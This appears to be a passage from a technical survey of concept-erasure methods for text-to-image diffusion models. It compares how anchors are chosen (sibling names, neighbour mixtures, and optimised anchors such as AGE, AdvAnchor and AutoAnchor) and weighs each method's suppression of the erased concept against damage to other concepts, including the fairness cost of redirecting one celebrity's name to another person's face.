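In the earlier version, at least 12 of the celebrity anchors were also on the list to be erased, including Meryl Streep, Idris Elba, Morgan Freeman and Bob Dylan. The face recogniser would not have exposed this conflict, because the test checked only whether each image showed the person named in its prompt. In the October 2026 version, the instructions exclude anyone on the erasure list, and none of the new anchors is on it.

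That rule prevents swaps and chains, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SELECT still chooses each concept's anchor without regard to how many others on the list share it. A developer who wants to erase a whole family of concepts may also run out of suitable siblings.

If the purpose of the erasure is to stop a model from copying a company's characters, the closest siblings are among the worst anchors, because they may belong to the same company. SELECT's siblings for Mickey Mouse are Donald Duck, Goofy, Pluto and Daisy Duck, which all belong to Disney. Four of its five siblings for Hello Kitty belong to the company that owns her.

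### One person's name, another person's face

Sibling anchors for celebrities raise the fairness objection because the face that appears belongs to another real person. Zhang and colleagues tested prompts for a celebrity "in an official photo" or "at a public event", and the resulting image could pass for a mislabelled news photograph. If an actor asked to be removed because people were making degrading pictures of them, the same prompts might now produce degrading pictures of another actor who never agreed to be the substitute.

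The developer also chooses who takes on this risk. Under SELECT's instructions, the replacement must be a specific celebrity rather than a broad term such as "person" or "a woman", preferably someone in the same profession and, where appropriate, with a matching gender presentation. The replacement cannot be a relative, a frequent collaborator or anyone easily confused with the erased celebrity.

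The resulting anchors don't always follow these preferences. In the October 2026 version, Lupita Nyong'o appears about 15 times among the anchors for 100 celebrities, and Danny DeVito and Tilda Swinton appear about five times each. The paper prints the celebrities and their anchors as two separate lists, so the pairings are uncertain. If both lists are in the same order, Adam Driver is redirected to Lupita Nyong'o, Barack Obama to Greta Thunberg and Theresa May to Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

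One possible reason for the repetition is that some names are associated with few particular words in BERT, so they would get a low ratio against almost any celebrity. Redirecting many people to one face concentrates the burden on that person. In the linear picture, it also makes the changes more likely to add up on other faces.

Some anchors, including Keanu Reeves, David Bowie and Natalie Portman, were among the 100 celebrities whose likeness the model was supposed to preserve. These goals don't conflict for the editor, which can keep Keanu Reeves unchanged while redirecting another name to him. But the model then also produces a good likeness of Reeves when prompted with someone else's name.

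Li and colleagues redirect Superman to Batman and call this "knowledge editing", separate from their erasure experiments. That term describes redirecting to a sibling better than "erasure" does, because the edit gives the name a new and false meaning. A false meaning may be harmless for a corgi, but for people, Seo and colleagues' blend of three celebrities offers similar benefits with less risk of showing someone identifiable.

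### Mixing several neighbours

A method can also draw on several neighbours without choosing one as the anchor. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) introduces NLCE, which does this without training.

NLCE looks for neighbours among Wikipedia titles whose embeddings are close to the erased concept's. It discards abstract or obscure ones, then ranks the rest by how similar their generated images look. For Elon Musk, the ten neighbours include Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Tim Cook and Bill Gates.

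It then multiplies the key and value matrices by

$$P=(I-\beta P_e)+\gamma P_nP_e .$$

Here $P_e$ picks out the part of a vector that lies along the erased concept, and $P_n$ the part that lies along the neighbours. Both give more weight to the directions that matter most in each group. The first term removes the erased concept's part, and the second puts back whatever the removed part has in common with the neighbours. The settings $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how much NLCE removes and returns.

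In the two-dimensional example used earlier, the erased concept is at $(1,0)$ and a neighbour is at $(0.8,0.6)$. If $P$ acts on these vectors and $\beta=\gamma=1$, removal alone sends the erased concept to zero. Adding the returned part moves it to $(0.64,0.48)$, which is exactly in the neighbour's direction. The neighbour itself moves to $(0,0.6)$ after removal alone and to $(0.51,0.98)$ with the returned part, which raises its cosine similarity to its original position from 0.60 to 0.90. The formula therefore acts much like a sibling anchor when there is one neighbour, but with ten it sends the erased name to a weighted mixture of them.

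After this step, NLCE uses the model's attention maps to find regions of the image where traces of the concept remain. It weakens the concept's influence there and sets the internal image features to zero where the traces are strong.

Shi and colleagues tested NLCE on 34 kinds of flower and 94 dog breeds, where neighbours are especially close. They erased two flowers and two breeds, one at a time. In each case, NLCE preserved the other classes better than all nine competing methods, with accuracies between 75.9% and 84.2%. The erased concept disappeared completely in two cases but remained in 12% of images of camellias and 16% of images of Chesapeake Bay retrievers. RECE, a closed-form method, removed camellias and Chesapeake Bay retrievers completely, but its accuracy on the other classes was 70.2% and 61.5% respectively, compared with 84.2% and 79.1% for NLCE.

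After NLCE erased "Alpine sea holly", a classifier identified the images generated for that name as similar flowers, such as Mexican aster, clematis and oxeye daisy. None of these was on NLCE's list of neighbours. The erasure succeeded even though that list included Flor de la Mar, a Portuguese ship, and Mount Sunflower, a hill in Kansas.

When NLCE erased ten breeds at once, accuracy on the others was 91.9%, compared with 10.2% for UCE and 1.5% for MACE. Oddly, erasing ten breeds did less damage than erasing one. This is probably because, with several erased concepts, NLCE first checks which of them appear in the prompt or resemble it, and applies only the matching edits. Most prompts for other breeds may therefore reach an unedited model. Changing $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 1.2 left accuracy at 91.9%, which also suggests that the returned neighbours were not responsible for it.

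The value of $\gamma$ did matter when an erased and a retained celebrity appeared in the same prompt, which made the edit active. Accuracy on the retained celebrity was 94.7% with $\gamma=0.9$, but only 89.6% with 0.8 and 85.6% with 1.2, so returning either too much or too little of the neighbours reduced accuracy.

In the ten-breed test, the erased dogs were still recognisable in 26.8% of images. Shi and colleagues attribute part of this to "Chow", for which NLCE retrieved the restaurant chain Chi-Chi's, the former Singaporean president Wee Kim Wee and other vaguely similar-sounding names. Searching for "Chow (Dog Breed)" returned Pomeranians, corgis and collies. But one breed in ten can add at most ten percentage points to the average, so the other nine must still have been recognisable in at least 18% of their images.

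## Finding the anchor by optimisation

A developer can also compute an anchor from the image model's own responses, without first looking for a suitable name. Bui and colleagues argue that choosing anchors by hand becomes impractical when many concepts must be erased. They add that many concepts combine several attributes, so the best anchor may lie between words. *Erase but Preserve* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for cartoon characters, which are so distinctive that a close synonym or natural category can be hard to find.

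### Searching for the concept an edit harms most

The first of these searches looked for concepts to retain and kept the anchor fixed. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (Bui, Vuong et al., 2024) redirected every erased concept to a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or the empty prompt. Earlier methods had often protected the same neutral prompt in the hope that this would protect all other concepts.

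To test that hope, they erased "nudity" and "garbage truck" from separate copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how far CLIP scores fell for other concepts, using 200 images for each. Erasing "nudity" did the most harm to closely related concepts such as "women", "men" and "person". Erasing "garbage truck" harmed "boat", "car" and "bus". Neutral prompts hardly changed in either case, so retaining them does little to protect other concepts. Retaining "road" while erasing "garbage truck" preserved other concepts better than retaining the empty prompt did.

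Their method, Adversarial Preservation, therefore looks for the most damaged concept $c$ at every training step:

$$\min_{\theta'}\max_{c}\;\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(\varnothing)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c)\|^2 .$$

The inner maximisation finds the concept $c$ whose noise prediction has moved furthest from the original model's. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to continue the erasure and undo the damage to $c$.

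The search needs limits, because when the team let gradient steps move freely from the embedding of "garbage truck", the result soon collapsed into a background with the truck's colours. They switched to an Oxford list of 3,000 common English words and searched only the 100 closest to the erased concept in CLIP's text embedding, or 50 for nudity. Even then, the word found for "garbage truck" drifted from "truck" to "title", then "morning", and finally "great". The pictures generated from these words changed smoothly because the model was changing too, but a developer can learn very little from the word "great" about what the method is protecting.

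The shortlist also relies on text similarity, but the same paper shows that this predicts damage poorly. The empty prompt was closer to "nudity" in the text embedding than any other concept except "naked", yet its CLIP score fell least. Searching for longer also gave worse results. When the number of search steps per weight update rose from two to eight, the share of preserved objects that a classifier ranked first fell from 63.8% to 54.1%.

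Bui and colleagues also noticed that when they erased several concepts at once, garbage trucks and cassette players ended up as much the same background-like picture, because both had the empty prompt as their anchor. They suggested studying whether each concept should have a different anchor.

### Adaptive Guided Erasure

Largely the same team took up that suggestion in Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), which searches for the anchor itself. Tests of fixed anchors had convinced Bui and colleagues that a good anchor is closely related to the erased concept without being a synonym. AGE looks for one with this objective:

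$$\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{e}\;\max_{a}\Big[\underbrace{\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(a)\|^2}_{\text{redirection}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(a)-\epsilon_{\theta}(a)\|^2}_{\text{preservation}}\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_e$ is an average over the erased concepts.

The weight updates reduce both terms. These terms work as they do in the general form of the edit, except that the anchor is now also the retained concept.

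The search for $a$ increases both terms. A large redirection term means that the anchor differs from the erased concept, so increasing it should rule out synonyms. A large preservation term means that the edit has disturbed the anchor. Erasure mostly damages nearby concepts, so increasing this term should favour anchors closely related to the erased concept.

Gradient steps can't move from one word to another, so AGE gives each candidate word $i$ a score $\pi_i$ and uses a technique called Gumbel-Softmax to turn the scores into weights. In its usual form, the anchor is

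$$a=\sum_i w_i c_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp\big((\pi_i+g_i)/\gamma\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\pi_j+g_j)/\gamma\big)},$$

where $c_i$ is the word's embedding, $g_i$ is random noise and $\gamma$ is the temperature. Gradient steps can then adjust the scores. Leaving out the noise, two words with scores of 0.5 and 0.3 would receive weights of 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 1, but 0.88 and 0.12 at 0.1.

All words start with equal scores. At each training step, AGE picks one erased concept, retrieves its saved scores, updates them once to raise the objective, and then updates the model's weights to lower it. With 1,000 steps and five erased concepts, each anchor receives about 200 updates.

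AGE uses a temperature of 0.1, which mixes words very little. Even if the words had equal scores, the noise alone would give the top word more than ten times the weight of the runner-up about 80% of the time. In AGE's experiments, preservation got worse as the temperature rose from 0.01 to 2. These results only weakly support the idea that the best destination lies between words.

Blending embeddings doesn't always blend pictures, either. When the team moved gradually from the embedding of "English springer" to that of "church", the picture changed smoothly, but when they moved towards "border collie", it switched abruptly from one breed to the other about halfway.

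### Results on objects

The main test used ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. The team erased five at a time, in four groupings, and generated 500 images for each class. The results in the table are based on a classifier's top five guesses.

| Method | Erased objects not recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% |
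| Kumari and colleagues | 96.8% | 66.5% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| Adversarial Preservation | 96.1% | 79.9% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% |

AGE preserved the other five classes almost as well as the original model, but its suppression was about four points lower than UCE's. The gain was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where AGE preserved 83.4%, compared with 75.5% for ESD.

### Whether the objective favours close relatives

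On their project page, Bui and colleagues say AGE explicitly excludes concepts identical to the erased one. The objective contains no such rule, only a redirection term that grows with distance from the erased concept. At first, this term gives synonyms a low score, but it also favours a distant concept over a sibling. The preservation term can't correct this at the start of training, because the edited and original models are still identical and the term is zero for every candidate.

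The redirection term also measures distance from the edited model's current response, which changes as editing proceeds. Once the edited model produces libraries for the prompt "church", its response is close to the original model's response to "library" and far from the original model's response to "chapel". A synonym such as "chapel" can therefore score badly at first and well later.

The two-dimensional example used earlier shows both effects. Suppose that an edit has moved the erased concept from $(1,0)$ all the way to a sibling at $(0.6,0.8)$, and has moved every other concept in proportion to its overlap with the erased one. The terms then have these values:

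| Candidate | Redirection before the edit | Redirection after | Preservation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, (0.98, 0.20) | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Sibling, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Distant concept, (0, −1) | 2.00 | 3.60 | 0 |

With $\lambda=1$, the setting AGE uses, the distant concept has the highest total both before and after the edit. When $\lambda$ is above about 4, the synonym has the highest total after the edit. The sibling never does, although it is the kind of anchor the method is supposed to find. Real models aren't linear, so this doesn't prove that AGE behaves the same way, but it shows that the objective alone doesn't guarantee a closely related anchor.

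The shortlist is probably much of the reason the anchor stays close to the erased concept. AGE also searches only the 100 candidates closest to that concept in the text embedding, so even the most distant may be fairly close. How close depends on the vocabulary. In the Oxford list, the nearest words to "garbage truck" include "bus" and "engine", but also "divorce", "opinion" and "yeah". ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many other vehicles.

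The team compared four vocabularies while erasing five objects. Adversarial Preservation had gone through a similar test with two of them, though possibly on a different group of five:

| Vocabulary | AGE: erased objects not recognised | AGE: others recognised | Adversarial Preservation: erased objects not recognised | Adversarial Preservation: others recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 93.5% | 94.4% | – | – |
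| Oxford words | 87.7% | 85.4% | 95.6% | 83.0% |
| CLIP tokens | 85.0% | 87.6% | 94.8% | 87.2% |
| ChatGPT's suggestions | 41.8% | 96.5% | – | – |

With the Oxford or CLIP vocabulary, AGE preserved other objects only slightly better than its predecessor, Adversarial Preservation, and erased less. Its large lead in the main results came from using the ImageNet vocabulary, while Adversarial Preservation used Oxford words. The ImageNet list also contains the classes that the benchmark uses to measure preservation, and AGE trains the model to keep any of these that the search picks as an anchor. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the lead comes from optimising the anchor.

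The clearest test of whether the search avoids synonyms used a list from ChatGPT, which the team asked for 100 objects that resemble the erased one but are not it. From the list for "church", the search chose "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", and churches remained visible in the generated images. Erasure was stronger with ImageNet classes, where the anchors began close to the erased concept and drifted towards less related ones, which is consistent with an objective that rewards distance.

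Raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 2 improved preservation and weakened erasure, as expected if the preservation term draws the search towards close relatives. But raising $\lambda$ also makes preservation count for more when the model's weights are updated, so it could produce the same result without changing the anchors.

AGE had more trouble erasing longer lists of concepts. When the team erased 25 ImageNet concepts at once and tested 75 others, using the ImageNet vocabulary preserved 91.8% but left the erased concept recognisable in about a third of images. With the Oxford vocabulary, AGE did only slightly better than ESD on both measures. The team also tried a short vocabulary, choosing by hand words they knew were related to the erased concepts, such as "dog", "car" and "instrument". This matched the ImageNet vocabulary on preservation and erased slightly more, but it requires the manual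 choice that the search was meant to replace.

### Anchors for nudity and artists

For "nudity", the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy". Bui and colleagues found that all three were closer in CLIP's embedding to "feet" than to words for breasts or genitals. This may explain why the edited model still drew bare feet but far fewer other exposed body parts.

At a threshold of 0.5, a nudity detector flagged 1.53% of the images AGE generated from 4,703 risky prompts, compared with 1.70% for Adversarial Preservation and 2.36% for ESD. At the more sensitive threshold of 0.3, it flagged 5.06% of AGE's images and 3.64% of Adversarial Preservation's. AGE had a better FID than Adversarial Preservation on everyday captions, at 14.20 against 15.52. Since Adversarial Preservation redirects to a neutral prompt, searching for the anchor seems to have helped general image quality more than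 it helped suppression.

Results for artists followed the same pattern. AGE's CLIP score was 22.44 on erased artists and 30.45 on retained ones, while its predecessor scored 21.57 and 30.13. The team asked ChatGPT for the vocabulary for this test, requesting phrases resembling "painting" and artistic concepts similar to a given artist's style.

### Starting from the erased concept itself

In *AdvAnchor*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) construct an anchor instead of choosing one from a vocabulary. After testing word anchors, they wanted one that resembles the erased concept but lacks its defining attributes. They add a small vector, called a perturbation, to the embedding of the erased name. In the prompt "a picture of a Van Gogh's painting", for example, only the part for "Van Gogh" changes.

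Gradient steps adjust the perturbation until the original model's prediction for the altered prompt is orthogonal to its prediction for the unaltered one, meaning that their cosine similarity is zero. The team tried two versions of this condition:

$$\cos\big(\epsilon(a),\epsilon(e)\big)=0,\qquad \cos\big(\epsilon(a)-\epsilon(\varnothing),\;\epsilon(e)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big)=0 .$$

The whole-prediction version, on the left, compares the model's full predictions, while the difference version, on the right, compares only what each prompt adds to the unconditional prediction.

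The whole-prediction version requires a much bigger change, because most of a noise prediction comes from the noisy picture and is similar for any prompt. Suppose the unconditional prediction is $(10,0)$ and the prediction for Van Gogh is $(10,1)$. An anchor with the prediction $(11,0)$ satisfies the difference version, since the anchor and Van Gogh prompts add $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to the unconditional prediction, which are orthogonal. But the cosine similarity between the anchor's whole prediction and Van Gogh's is still 0.995. A similarity of zero would require an anchor prediction such as $(-1,10)$, which is no longer a sensible estimate of the noise.

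AdvAnchor alternates between the search and the erasure. For each noisy training picture, it adjusts the perturbation for up to 30 steps, stopping early if the cosine reaches zero. It then updates the cross-attention weights once to make the erased name behave like the current anchor, with a penalty for changing the model's output for the empty prompt. It repeats this for 50 weight updates, so the search takes up to 1,500 steps in total.

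The team erased nine artists one at a time and trained a classifier to recognise their styles:

| Method | Erased style recognised | Other eight styles recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| SDD (empty prompt) | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| ESD | 2.8% | 87.1% |
| Kumari and colleagues (broader category) | 20.9% | 94.2% |
| AdvAnchor, whole prediction | 4.2% | 94.1% |
| AdvAnchor, difference | 10.2% | 95.8% |

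The whole-prediction version suppressed the erased style almost as well as ESD and damaged other styles much less. The difference version preserved other styles best but left more of the erased style. Van Gogh's style was the hardest to remove, and the classifier still recognised it in 34.0% and 31.2% of images under the two versions.

The advantage over the plain empty prompt depends almost entirely on one artist, Kilian Eng. SDD failed to erase his style, which the classifier recognised in 96.4% of images. Across the other eight artists, SDD's average is 3.9%, slightly lower than the 4.3% for AdvAnchor's whole-prediction version, and the two preserved other styles about equally well. The whole-prediction version also has a high FID for erased styles, so it is unclear whether its images for those styles are still good paintings.

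On nine kinds of object, the whole-prediction version did better than the others on both measures. The classifier recognised the erased object in 3.1% of images and other objects in 85.7%, compared with 5.9% and 81.0% for ESD. The difference version scored 18.3% and 82.9%, almost the same as the 16.8% and 82.5% for Kumari and colleagues' method, which redirects the erased object to a broader category.

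### Settling the anchor before the edit

AGE and the standard form of AdvAnchor keep updating the anchor while they update the model's weights. A series of anchors therefore shapes the finished model, and a developer who inspects only the last one may miss the effects of the earlier ones.

AdvAnchor's own tests suggest that alternating between updates to the perturbation and the model isn't necessary. Zhao and colleagues also ran a version that finishes the perturbation before changing the model. When they erased nudity using the whole-prediction condition, this version left 103 images with exposed body parts, compared with 107 for the alternating version and 815 for the original model. Accuracy on everyday objects was almost the same, at 53.7% and 53.8%. The FID was slightly worse, at 24.9 against 23.4, but finishing the perturbation first gives the developer a single anchor to examine.

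*AutoAnchor* (Wen, Zeng and Ding, July 2026) also fixes the anchor in advance. It starts with sentences that contain the erased concept, blanks the concept out, has a language model fill the gap, and collects the most frequent replacements. It then groups the replacements by their embeddings, discards any in the same group as the erased concept, and averages the rest.

The anchor starts as this average, and gradient steps adjust it until its attention maps match those of the erased concept, so that both influence the same regions of a picture. A penalty keeps the anchor within a set range of distances from the erased concept. This addresses the weakness in AGE's objective by preventing the anchor from becoming either a synonym or a distant concept.

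In a test of erasing Van Gogh's style with Kumari and colleagues' method, the CLIP score for the erased style was 30.85 with the usual anchor, 31.29 with the average and 25.02 with the optimised anchor. The score for retained concepts rose from 32.69 with the usual anchor to 34.07 with the average and 34.98 with the optimised anchor.

Across seven erasure methods, optimisation lowered the score for the erased style by an average of 6.28%. The paper reports a rise of 0.55% for the unoptimised average, but that figure includes an arithmetic error for one method, and the printed scores give a fall of about 0.3%. Optimisation clearly helped, but mainly with ESD and Kumari and colleagues' method. For four of the seven methods, the improvement was under 2%, which the team treats as within the margin of error.

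Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that unsuitable anchors harm the model, but it assumes that an edit with such an anchor points in a more or less random direction. Realistic images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of latents, and nearly every random direction in a high-dimensional space leads off a thin surface. Under that assumption, the edit pushes almost entirely away from the manifold. The proof doesn't show that redirecting Van Gogh to "painting" is like choosing a direction at random.

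### Anchors for cartoon characters

*Erase but Preserve* (August 2026) learns an embedding for a made-up word, "Anchor*". One part of the training makes the coarse outline of the anchor's pictures match that of the character being erased, and another makes the anchor bad at reproducing the fine details of a reference picture. The anchor for Snoopy should therefore have roughly his shape without the features that make him recognisable.

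Li and colleagues mainly use these anchors during generation, without editing the weights. They let the picture's layout form under the original prompt, then replace the character's embedding with the anchor. Across 80 characters, a vision-language model recognised the character in 6.0% of images, compared with 66.9% for the original model. The rate rose to 21.0% without the training on details and to 55.0% without the training on outlines, because the search then failed to find a usable anchor.

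They also put the anchors into four methods that do edit the weights, in place of the empty prompt or "toy". The figures show how often the vision-language model still recognised the character:

| Editing method | Empty prompt or "toy" | Optimised anchor |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| ESD | 36.0% | 13.6% |
| Kumari and colleagues | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| MACE | 9.0% | 17.5% |

The optimised anchors kept more of each picture's original structure in all four cases, but with MACE they nearly doubled the share of images in which the character was recognisable. A similar outline may be enough to make some characters recognisable. The comparison also favours optimisation because it doesn't include a named anchor chosen for each character, such as "dog" for Snoopy.

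### Inspecting the anchor and paying for the search

If a developer redirects Grumpy Cat to "cat", anyone can tell from the name what the edit is supposed to produce. An anchor found by optimisation is a list of several hundred numbers, and nobody can tell this by reading them. The developer can instead use the original model to generate images from the anchor and look at them, which is straightforward when the anchor is fixed but laborious when it changes at every step.

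The check matters because these objectives cover only the erased concept and the quality of other images. In *Erase but Preserve*, training steers the anchor away from one character's details but does not stop it from resembling another company's character. An optimised anchor for a celebrity could likewise resemble another real person, even though nobody chose that person.

Search time varies widely between methods. Adversarial Preservation took up to an hour on a high-end graphics processor for most concepts and up to six for nudity, including the erasure itself. AGE searches only 100 candidates because it has to process the embeddings of its entire vocabulary. AutoAnchor added about 4% to the time needed to erase Mickey Mouse and 8% for Van Gogh or nudity, an average of 37 to 72 seconds. *Erase but Preserve* can reuse an anchor in any model with the same text encoder, so a search on Stable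 Diffusion 1.4 need not be repeated for 1.5. GRACE, the method by Gong and colleagues, needs no search, but its anchor has no name.

The argument that choosing anchors by hand doesn't scale is also somewhat weaker than when AGE appeared, because the methods of Zhang and colleagues and of *Differential Vector Erasure* choose a named anchor automatically. A person can still read and correct the resulting list of words.

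## Experiments that change only the anchor

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparisons between complete methods, so a better score could come from the anchor, the retained concepts or the editing procedure. Four teams have also tested different anchors while keeping the method the same. These tests can settle the main claim for close anchors, that they spare other concepts, only if they also measure how well the target concept is suppressed, because an edit that erases nothing also leaves other concepts intact.

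### Where the damage falls

Bui and colleagues built the NetFive test set from 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has a central concept and four neighbours, chosen by how easily a classifier confuses the images rather than by the distance between the words. The team generated 500 images of each central concept and counted which other classes appeared most often in the classifier's top ten guesses. For "English springer", Clumber spaniel appeared in the top ten for 315 images, English setter for 160, Blenheim spaniel for 45 and Border collie for 39. For "church", monastery appeared 445 times and library only 17.

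The team then redirected each of the 25 concepts in turn to the empty prompt, generated 500 images for every concept in the set, and recorded the loss

$$\Delta(e,c)=G_0(c)-G_e(c),$$

where $G_0(c)$ is the share of images with $c$ among the classifier's top five guesses before the edit, and $G_e(c)$ is the share after erasing $e$.

After "English springer" was erased, the classifier no longer found that breed in any image. The other dogs also became harder to recognise, while most vehicles, buildings and instruments barely changed. Across the set, erasing a concept likewise mainly harmed similar concepts, though erasing one could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first.

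Bell cotes and oboes were exceptions. The original model drew them recognisably in only about 60% to 80% of images, and images of them got worse whatever the team erased, including Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns and nudity. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile concepts were bell cotes and projectors. Concepts that a model draws unreliably seem easy to disturb, as volleyballs were on FLUX.

Top-five recognition is a lenient test. When the team counted only the classifier's first guess, the local pattern was weaker, and recognition of oboes fell by more than 30 points after every erasure. The large losses are local, but smaller ones can affect more distant concepts.

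Erasing a concept mainly damaged nearby concepts, whichever anchor Bui and colleagues used, as the least-squares formula would suggest. In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues, neighbours of the erased concept lost six to ten times as much as randomly chosen concepts under all five kinds of anchor.

Painters' styles behave similarly. Zhao and colleagues found that erasing Cézanne considerably damaged the model's ability to imitate Van Gogh, Jackson Pollock and Caravaggio, while erasing Keith Haring hardly affected the other artists. A classifier recognised the other eight styles in 87.8% of images after SDD redirected Cézanne to the empty prompt, and in 85.1% after Kumari and colleagues' method redirected him to a broader category. For Haring, the figures were 94.3% and 95.4%. The choice of artist to erase made more difference than the choice between these two methods.

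### Seven anchors for the same concept

For one concept in each NetFive group, Bui and colleagues compared seven anchors: a synonym, two related concepts, a general category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

They chose synonyms using ChatGPT, a thesaurus and image searches, and kept a synonym only if the classifier placed the erased concept in its top five for more than half of the original model's images. "Waste collection vehicle" passed with 100%, slightly more than "garbage truck" itself. A synonym in this test is therefore a prompt that still produces the erased concept. As expected, synonyms did the least damage to other concepts and also erased the least.

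Anchors that were related to the erased concept but not synonyms of it preserved the other concepts best in all five groups. Examples include Clumber spaniel for English springer, and moving van or school bus for garbage truck. The two unrelated anchors damaged the other concepts about as much as the empty prompt did.

The general category is a popular anchor, but redirecting to it still harmed related concepts. Redirecting "English springer" to "dog" harmed other dogs, and redirecting "French horn" to "musical instrument horn" harmed other instruments. These anchors also erased less. Bui and colleagues report top-five scores of 83% for garbage truck with "truck" as the anchor, 91% for French horn, and 78% for cassette player with "audio device". They define this score as the share of images in which the classifier still found the erased concept, so the erasures would have largely failed.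 Yet they say these anchors weakened erasure only slightly, and it is unclear what the figures mean.

The scoring also puts close anchors at a disadvantage. The classifier may well rank "garbage truck" among its top five classes for a picture of an ordinary truck, and NetFive's neighbours are by design classes that the classifier mixes up. A successful redirection from English springer to Clumber spaniel could therefore count as a partial failure.

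The test also favours close anchors because the anchors Clumber spaniel, moving van and school bus are among the neighbours that the team used to measure damage. The paper's general objective holds one concept fixed during the edit, and in earlier methods that concept was the anchor. If Bui and colleagues did the same here, each edit with a related anchor explicitly protected one of the four neighbours in its group.

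### Shared words and missing features

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar comparison before designing AdvAnchor. They asked ChatGPT for four words to replace each erased concept: the closest type, a type that the concept imitates, its parent class, and the least similar type. They fine-tuned a model for each choice and measured suppression on 1,000 images. They measured preservation on 2,000 images in other artists' styles when erasing a style, and on 1,859 images covering the ImageNet categories when erasing an object.

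Repeated training runs with identical settings gave noticeably different models, so the team trained three models for each erased concept and averaged the results. A small difference between two anchors may therefore be due to chance in a study that trains each model only once.

Anchor words closer to the erased concept often preserved other concepts better. The team also improved preservation while keeping the same anchor word, by adding identical text around the erased name and the anchor. For example, they matched "a picture of a Van Gogh's painting" with the same phrase using the anchor word in place of "Van Gogh", or put a long description of some other style before both names. Longer shared text generally preserved other concepts better.

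Shared text probably helps for the same reason a close anchor does. Two long prompts that differ in one word produce similar predictions, so training has a smaller gap to close. A smaller gap may also weaken the erasure, but the team's conclusions about similar words and shared sentences concern only preservation.

Their last comparison separates two aspects of closeness. ChatGPT wrote two descriptions of the anchor, both from instructions to include the features it shares with the erased concept. The instructions for the second also said to leave out the erased concept's defining features. In an invented example where the erased concept is "zebra" and the anchor is "horse", the first description might mention hooves, a mane and a patterned coat, and the second would leave out the pattern.

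Descriptions without the defining features usually did better than the other anchors on both suppression and preservation. This suggests that an anchor can resemble the erased concept in many ways as long as it lacks the features that identify it. A single word often can't be adjusted this precisely. But the two descriptions probably also differed in length and wording, so the missing features may not explain the whole improvement.

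### What close anchors cost in suppression

The most detailed figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested five kinds of anchor on ten concepts: cat, corgi, Pikachu, Hello Kitty, Mickey Mouse, the Eiffel Tower, garbage truck, ambulance, knife and teddy bear. For "cat", the anchors were:

- near-synonyms: "kitten" and "house cat"
- similar in appearance: "tiger" and "lynx"
- generic: "animal" and the empty prompt
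- siblings: "raccoon", "elephant", "giraffe", "bear", "wolf" and "rabbit"
- distant: "chair" and "airplane"

They kept the editing method and its settings the same throughout. If $R_c$ is the strength of the model's response to concept $c$, suppression is

$$S=1-\frac{R_e(\text{edited})}{R_e(\text{original})},$$

and damage is one minus the average of the same ratio over a set of other concepts. The wider pool in the table uses a slightly different formula that counts losses but ignores gains, so random variation alone would produce some apparent damage. Dividing the damage to neighbours by the suppression gives the last column.

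| Anchor | Suppression | Response remaining | Damage to neighbours | Damage to random concepts | Damage to wider pool | Neighbour damage per unit of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | 4.23% | 95.77% | 1.38% | 0.22% | 0.85% | 0.33 |
| Similar in appearance | 10.08% | 89.92% | 1.98% | 0.20% | 1.25% | 0.20 |
| Generic | 12.92% | 87.08% | 2.56% | 0.28% | 1.47% | 0.20 |
| Sibling | 15.52% | 84.48% | 2.29% | 0.28% | 1.27% | 0.15 |
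| Distant | 25.29% | 74.71% | 4.54% | 0.44% | 2.52% | 0.18 |

Near-synonyms did the least damage to neighbouring concepts, but they hardly erased anything. Relative to how much they erased, they did the most damage of the five anchor types. Close anchors therefore do less damage partly because they erase less.

The evidence for sibling anchors is stronger. They suppressed the erased concept more than generic anchors did and still harmed its neighbours less. Compared with distant anchors, they caused half the damage but achieved only about three-fifths of the suppression. If damage grows in proportion to suppression, a distant anchor weakened to match the siblings' 15.52% suppression would cause damage of about 2.8%, compared with 2.29% for the siblings. At equal suppression, siblings would therefore cause about a fifth less damage, rather than half as much.

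In the linear picture, a neighbour always moves a fixed fraction of the distance the erased concept moves, so the last column should be roughly constant. Four of the five values lie between 0.15 and 0.20, a reasonable fit. Near-synonyms may be the exception because they can move the erased concept's embedding without changing what the model draws. The neighbours then shift a little, but the erased concept is barely suppressed.

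Zhang and colleagues don't state how they measured the response behind their suppression scores, but their other figures suggest CLIP similarity. In a related test on 100 objects, the response fell by 0.055 on average and about 81% of it remained. This implies a starting value of roughly 0.29, which is a typical CLIP similarity between a picture and its caption.

CLIP similarity doesn't fall to zero when a concept disappears, since even an unrelated picture has some similarity to the text. In the team's main object tests, redirecting "cat" to "dog" lowered the CLIP score for cat prompts by 24%, from 27.73 to 21.01, and the classifier no longer detected a cat in any image. When "dog" was erased, the score fell by 16% and the classifier still detected dogs in 3% of images. The average suppression of 15.52% for siblings could therefore include many complete erasures.

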